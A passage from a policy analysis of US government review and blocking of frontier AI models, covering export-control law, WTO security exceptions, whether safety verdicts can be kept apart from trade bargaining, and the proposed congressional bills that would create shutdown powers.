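A government can want its own tests without suspecting anyone of bad faith. In the worked example, the honest reviewer cleared 20 dangerous models. If an equally good second reviewer checked everything the first had cleared, it would catch 18 of the 20, but it would also wrongly stop 72 safe models. It would catch that many dangerous models only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's. Two institutes that run the same tests on the same software will tend to miss the same dangers, which is a drawback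 of everybody using Inspect.

Allies would be showing distrust if they began repeating tests in areas where they used to accept American results, as EASA did. That change is hard to detect with AI because allies never relied on American reviews of models. UK AISI opened in 2023, before any of the events that might have made Britain suspicious, and has tested American models from the start. So far its work looks much more like an addition to American testing than a rejection of it.

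An ally's power to reject a verdict is also lopsided. It can keep out a model that Washington has cleared, at least if its own law allows that. But it can't get a hosted model that Washington has blocked, even if its own experts think the danger is imaginary.

### Can allies afford to distrust American reviews?

Sceptics can reply that distrust of the reviewers matters less than it seems, because allies will use American models anyway. Chatham House argued in July that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI. But it also said that most countries depend on some part of American technology. Britain did not retaliate when it lost access in September. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain responded to the reversal by preparing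 to call for tougher security and for international regulation.

Allies keep buying American models because they depend on them, but that dependence doesn't make them believe American warnings. A British bank can use an American model every day while British officials discount an American warning about the next one. If the warning is true, discounting it could lead to serious harm.

A better reply is that strict American review might make foreigners trust American models more. The June shutdown showed that Washington was prepared to hurt one of America's most important companies. Suppose the reviewer in the example becomes stricter and blocks 95% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. It now clears 650 models, of which 10 are dangerous, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous falls from 2.7% to 1.5%. A hospital in Toronto might reasonably prefer a model that had passed such a review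 to an unreviewed one.

To an outsider, a reviewer that has become stricter looks much like one that withholds models to bargain, because both block more models than before. But cleared models become safer only if the reviewer has become stricter. An ally can tell the difference only by testing many cleared models itself or by seeing the results of others' tests.

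## Whether law can keep safety review apart from trade talks

An ally that cannot see American test results might still trust the reviewers if the law stopped officials from trading the reviewers' verdicts for concessions. Existing law does very little to stop them. Officials may not charge a fee for an export licence, but no American statute clearly forbids them from granting one because another government has repealed a tax. Members of Congress proposed several new laws in the second half of 2026, and at least one would make such a trade harder to make and easier to notice.

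### What export law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports that would add to another country's military strength and endanger the United States. It also allows restrictions "necessary to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States", a much wider ground. A president who wanted France to drop its digital tax could call that a foreign policy goal.

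Courts can do little to keep safety review apart from trade talks. A company can normally ask a judge to strike down a federal decision that is arbitrary or badly explained, but Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that allows such challenges. The company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers by blacklisting it over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington said that foreign policy can include human rights, and that a company making this argument must identify a clear and specific prohibition that officials have broken.

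The ban on licence fees is probably specific enough. It covers any fee for submitting, processing or considering an application, which may be why the government took its share of Nvidia's H200 revenue through an import tariff. But the ban doesn't cover a demand that France repeal a tax. Even a developer that could prove Commerce was holding up its licence over the French tax would struggle to name a rule that officials had broken.

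Companies that apply for an ordinary licence get some protection from delay. Commerce must decide the application or send it to the president within 90 days, and it must tell an applicant why it intends to refuse, as far as security permits. The deadline is paused while American officials ask the buyer's government for assurances about how the item will be used. The rules therefore already provide for demands on other governments, but only about the item itself, and nothing prevents a negotiator from bringing up an unrelated issue, such as a tax, during the pause.

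The company-specific letters that Commerce used in June come before any of this. A senior official can impose the licence requirement by telephone if written notice follows within two working days. The company must then apply for a licence, at which point the usual protections should begin, but Lutnick restored access to Anthropic's models through further letters instead. The Act also generally keeps licensing information confidential, so a bank in Tokyo could not have found out why it was waiting.

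### The WTO's security exception

An ally might complain to the World Trade Organization, but WTO rules fit hosted models badly. The agreement on goods generally forbids export bans, and that rule covers chips. Access to a model on an American server is a service, and the agreement on services mostly protects foreign sellers rather than buyers. Germany may therefore have no claim when its banks can't get access to Mythos 5.

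If a case did go ahead, Washington would invoke the security exception. Both agreements let a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States holds that each government alone can judge whether the exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019, when one ruled on Russia's use of the exception to defend its restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. The panel decided for itself that there was an emergency, then asked only whether Russia's measures were a plausible way to protect the interests Russia had named, and ruled in Russia's favor.

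A year later another panel applied something close to a test for unrelated demands. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar and failed to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was copying a Qatari sports channel. The panel accepted that security could justify keeping the channel's owner from hiring Saudi lawyers, but it found no connection between Saudi security and letting the pirates go unpunished. A panel would probably also find no connection between security and withholding a model over a digital tax, if the demand were on record. But if American officials had mentioned only hacking, the panel would accept their explanation as plausible.

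Washington could also ignore a ruling against it. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the security defence of American steel and aluminium tariffs because they saw no emergency. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members left because Washington had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never became binding. Canada has even fewer grounds for a challenge under its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, whose security exception does not list any qualifying circumstances.

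### The Commerce Department's four jobs

The Commerce Department tests models through CAISI, licenses technology through BIS, and promotes American exports through its International Trade Administration. The US Trade Representative formally leads trade negotiations, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick has taken a large part in them. He can therefore learn from CAISI what a model can do, decide through BIS who gets it, and then meet ministers from countries whose companies are waiting for it.

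Congress has separated promotion from safety before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress gave regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new commission also licenses exports of nuclear fuel, so President Carter had to overrule it publicly to keep supplying India's Tarapur plant. The commission's independence could not stop a determined president, but it meant everybody could see that the decision was political.

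There are good reasons to keep the jobs together, however. Officials who deal with exporters know how a restriction will affect them, while an agency that would be blamed for attacks but not for lost sales has little reason to clear anything. A second agency would also have to compete with CAISI for the same few testers. Moving the decision to an intelligence agency might take it out of trade talks but make it more secret.

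A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would give the Department of Homeland Security an emergency shutdown power, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That department does not negotiate trade deals, although its customs officers collect the tariffs. A smaller change would leave CAISI and BIS in the Commerce Department but bar anyone negotiating with a country from deciding on that country's access to models. This would rule out Lutnick in many cases, and Commerce would keep all its expertise.

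### Safeguards and ways round them

Published criteria would stop officials from inventing a standard after choosing the winner. The Center for American Progress argues that under secret rules, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, but not the Democratic National Committee, just before an election. It could also favor one allied country over another in this way. But officials can evade this limit by writing vague criteria. A requirement that a foreign bank be "reliable" would exclude very few banks or nearly all of them, depending on who applied it.

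A closed list of permitted grounds would help keep safety review apart from trade talks. If officials could restrict a model only for listed dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, they could not cite foreign policy in general. But they would then be tempted to stretch the listed dangers. In 2018 the first Trump administration cited national security to put tariffs on Canadian steel, although Canada is a military ally and its steel posed little danger.

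Deadlines address the least visible form of pressure, which is not answering. Their effect depends largely on what happens when officials miss one. If the developer may then release the model, a negotiator gains nothing by stalling, but a dangerous model could be released because the testers were busy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a review requirement of this kind binds developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If a missed deadline counts as a refusal, the public is safer, but a negotiator can still apply pressure by stalling. Officials can also pause the deadline by asking for more information, so there needs to be a limit on how often they may do that.

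Written reasons and court review work best together. In 2019 the Supreme Court reviewed a decision by an earlier commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, to add a citizenship question to the census. Ross said the question would help to enforce voting rights law. After comparing this reason with the department's own records, the Court concluded that it seemed contrived and sent the decision back. The question never appeared on the 2020 census. A judge could treat a false safety finding in the same way. But the Court was applying the Administrative Procedure Act, and export controls are exempt from that law. Officials can also avoid judges by making a request instead of an order, or by lifting a restriction before the case is heard. The developer would have to sue, and it may prefer to stay on good terms with the people who will review its next model.

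An explicit bar on unrelated conditions would give that developer a protection that current law lacks. Investment law has something close to such a bar. The committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies may impose conditions to reduce a security risk that arises from the deal. In June 2025 Trump approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel after such a review, and the companies promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028 and gave the government a "golden share" with a veto over some plant closures. Officials could argue that steelmaking capacity is a security matter. If a promise to invest can count as security, so could an ally's promise to buy American chips. A bar would therefore have to require each condition to address the particular danger that testers found in the model, and it would still miss unwritten conditions. Requiring officials to log every contact between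 reviewers and trade negotiators would make unwritten conditions riskier to impose.

Joint testing with allies makes it hard for officials to invent or exaggerate a danger, because British or Japanese testers would know what the model had done. But officials could agree with the allies on every test score and still clear one country's banks before another's. They could also keep the testers away from the model, as they briefly did with UK AISI in September.

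The Center for American Progress adds the possibility of a congressional override, but one would be hard to pass. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An override would usually need two-thirds of each house, and Congress could not agree to restore the ban on ZTE.

### Classified thresholds

The National Security Agency has to keep its hacking benchmark secret so that nobody can game it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a model crossed the threshold or an official changed the threshold.

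The government could publish who decides, how long a restriction lasts, how a country's organisations qualify for access and how they can appeal. Courts can also review decisions when some of the evidence is secret. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold the classified evidence. A developer could rely on that ruling, but a foreign hospital with no property in the United States probably could not.

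The best way to reassure allies is to let a few of their own people see the classified benchmark. The United States already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and cleared testers from those countries could run the benchmark and confirm the result. This would do little to reassure Poland or South Korea, which would have to trust the word of a country that got its own access by cooperating with the United States.

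### The bills before Congress

Support for a power to stop dangerous models is broad. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on such a power in September. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The proposals differ much more in how they would limit that power.

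| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Power over models | Limits relevant to bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July text sent to House committees; since revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model | July text: one permitted ground, written findings, time limits, hearing, court review |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff on 3 December | Developers need approval before release | Independent organisations assess the models |
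| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Commerce Secretary can block release | Government safety standards; emergency orders only for serious and immediate danger |
| Secure AI Development Act | Introduced in the Senate by Mark Warner on 21 July | Testing before deployment | A common testing framework |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked on 16 October; not introduced | Government can ask a court to block a model | Government must show the court an imminent catastrophic risk |

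*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills. All three would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, so none would take the decision away from the department that also negotiates on trade. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, and Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described Warner's bill. All the introduced bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one, which Democrats will control.

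The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed limits. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded the bill as pending before Guthrie's committee. It would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

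Each order would have to state what would end it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those conditions were met or the danger had passed. An official who kept a restriction in place until Seoul changed a tax would be breaking this rule, although the bill's emergency section does not mention unrelated conditions. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift an order. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court as arbitrary, the ground on which Ross's explanation for the census question failed.

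A determined Secretary could still get round these limits, for example by using a provisional order. The Secretary could issue one lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The order would go to Congress within three days but would not have to be published. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, but until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a single provisional order could have covered all of it.

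An order could also apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". This power has a good safety purpose, since officials could keep a model away from likely attackers without taking it from everyone. But it is also the power best suited to bargaining, because the Secretary could restrict one country's companies and leave another's alone. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had published methods for making one, so the department could avoid the requirement by keeping its methods classified.

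The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. The Secretary would also appoint that official, who is therefore unlikely to resist much. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, lists the office's many duties, from licensing outside assessors to reviewing incident reports. An office with so much to do and so little independence would be a weak check on the Secretary.

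The July text would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists this among the section's main features. If the clause worked, it would stop officials from using export law to avoid the safeguards. But whether it applies depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's June letter was about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, and another Secretary could write the same letter and deny that it had anything to do with catastrophe. The clause would also do little about requests like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6. It would make an improper restriction unenforceable, but OpenAI complied with that request even though it was already unenforceable.

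Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Under licensing, a model is unavailable until the regulator approves it, so the regulator could withhold it simply by delaying. The FRONTIER Act leaves a model available until the Secretary acts, so deadlines and published criteria matter much more in the MONITOR Act.

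The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government safety standards, which outsiders could compare with the government's decisions. The bill's sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model without the standards for judging models being in force.

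Anthropic's draft would prevent the most bargaining. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by first persuading a court that it was dangerous, and a trade dispute, such as one over a French tax, would be hard to use as evidence of that. But Anthropic would gain from rules that make its products hard to block, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

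### Speed, secrecy and a stronger lever

Hashim's complaint reflects a serious objection to safeguards in general. If testers find that a publicly available model can shut down hospitals, requiring officials to write reasons for a judge could delay an urgent response. Publishing the reasons could also show attackers what to try.

A workable rule could follow American surveillance law, which lets the attorney general approve emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent at once but requires an application to a special court within seven days. The court's judges can read classified evidence. A similar rule for AI models would let officials act immediately but require them to show a judge the test results within a week. The surveillance court has rarely refused the government, so allies should not expect strict scrutiny. But a negotiator who wanted to use a model as leverage in trade talks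 would need a security official to lie to a judge about the danger, and many officials would refuse.

The other objection is that legislation could increase the government's leverage over AI developers. Officials now rely on a doubtful reading of export law and on requests that a developer could refuse. A statute would remove the legal doubt, and the July FRONTIER text would add fines of up to $10 million a day and prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits. A future administration might use a new veto more freely than this one has used its improvised powers, and could point out that Congress had approved the veto.

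This objection is weaker because the legal doubts have not restrained officials or led Anthropic and OpenAI to refuse them. The executive has kept adding demands without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A new veto would therefore add more to the government's legal power than to its real power, and the limits attached to it would be mostly new. The exception is a licensing law that left export controls available. Officials could then delay a model under the licensing law and, after clearing it, use export controls to decide country by country who could have it.
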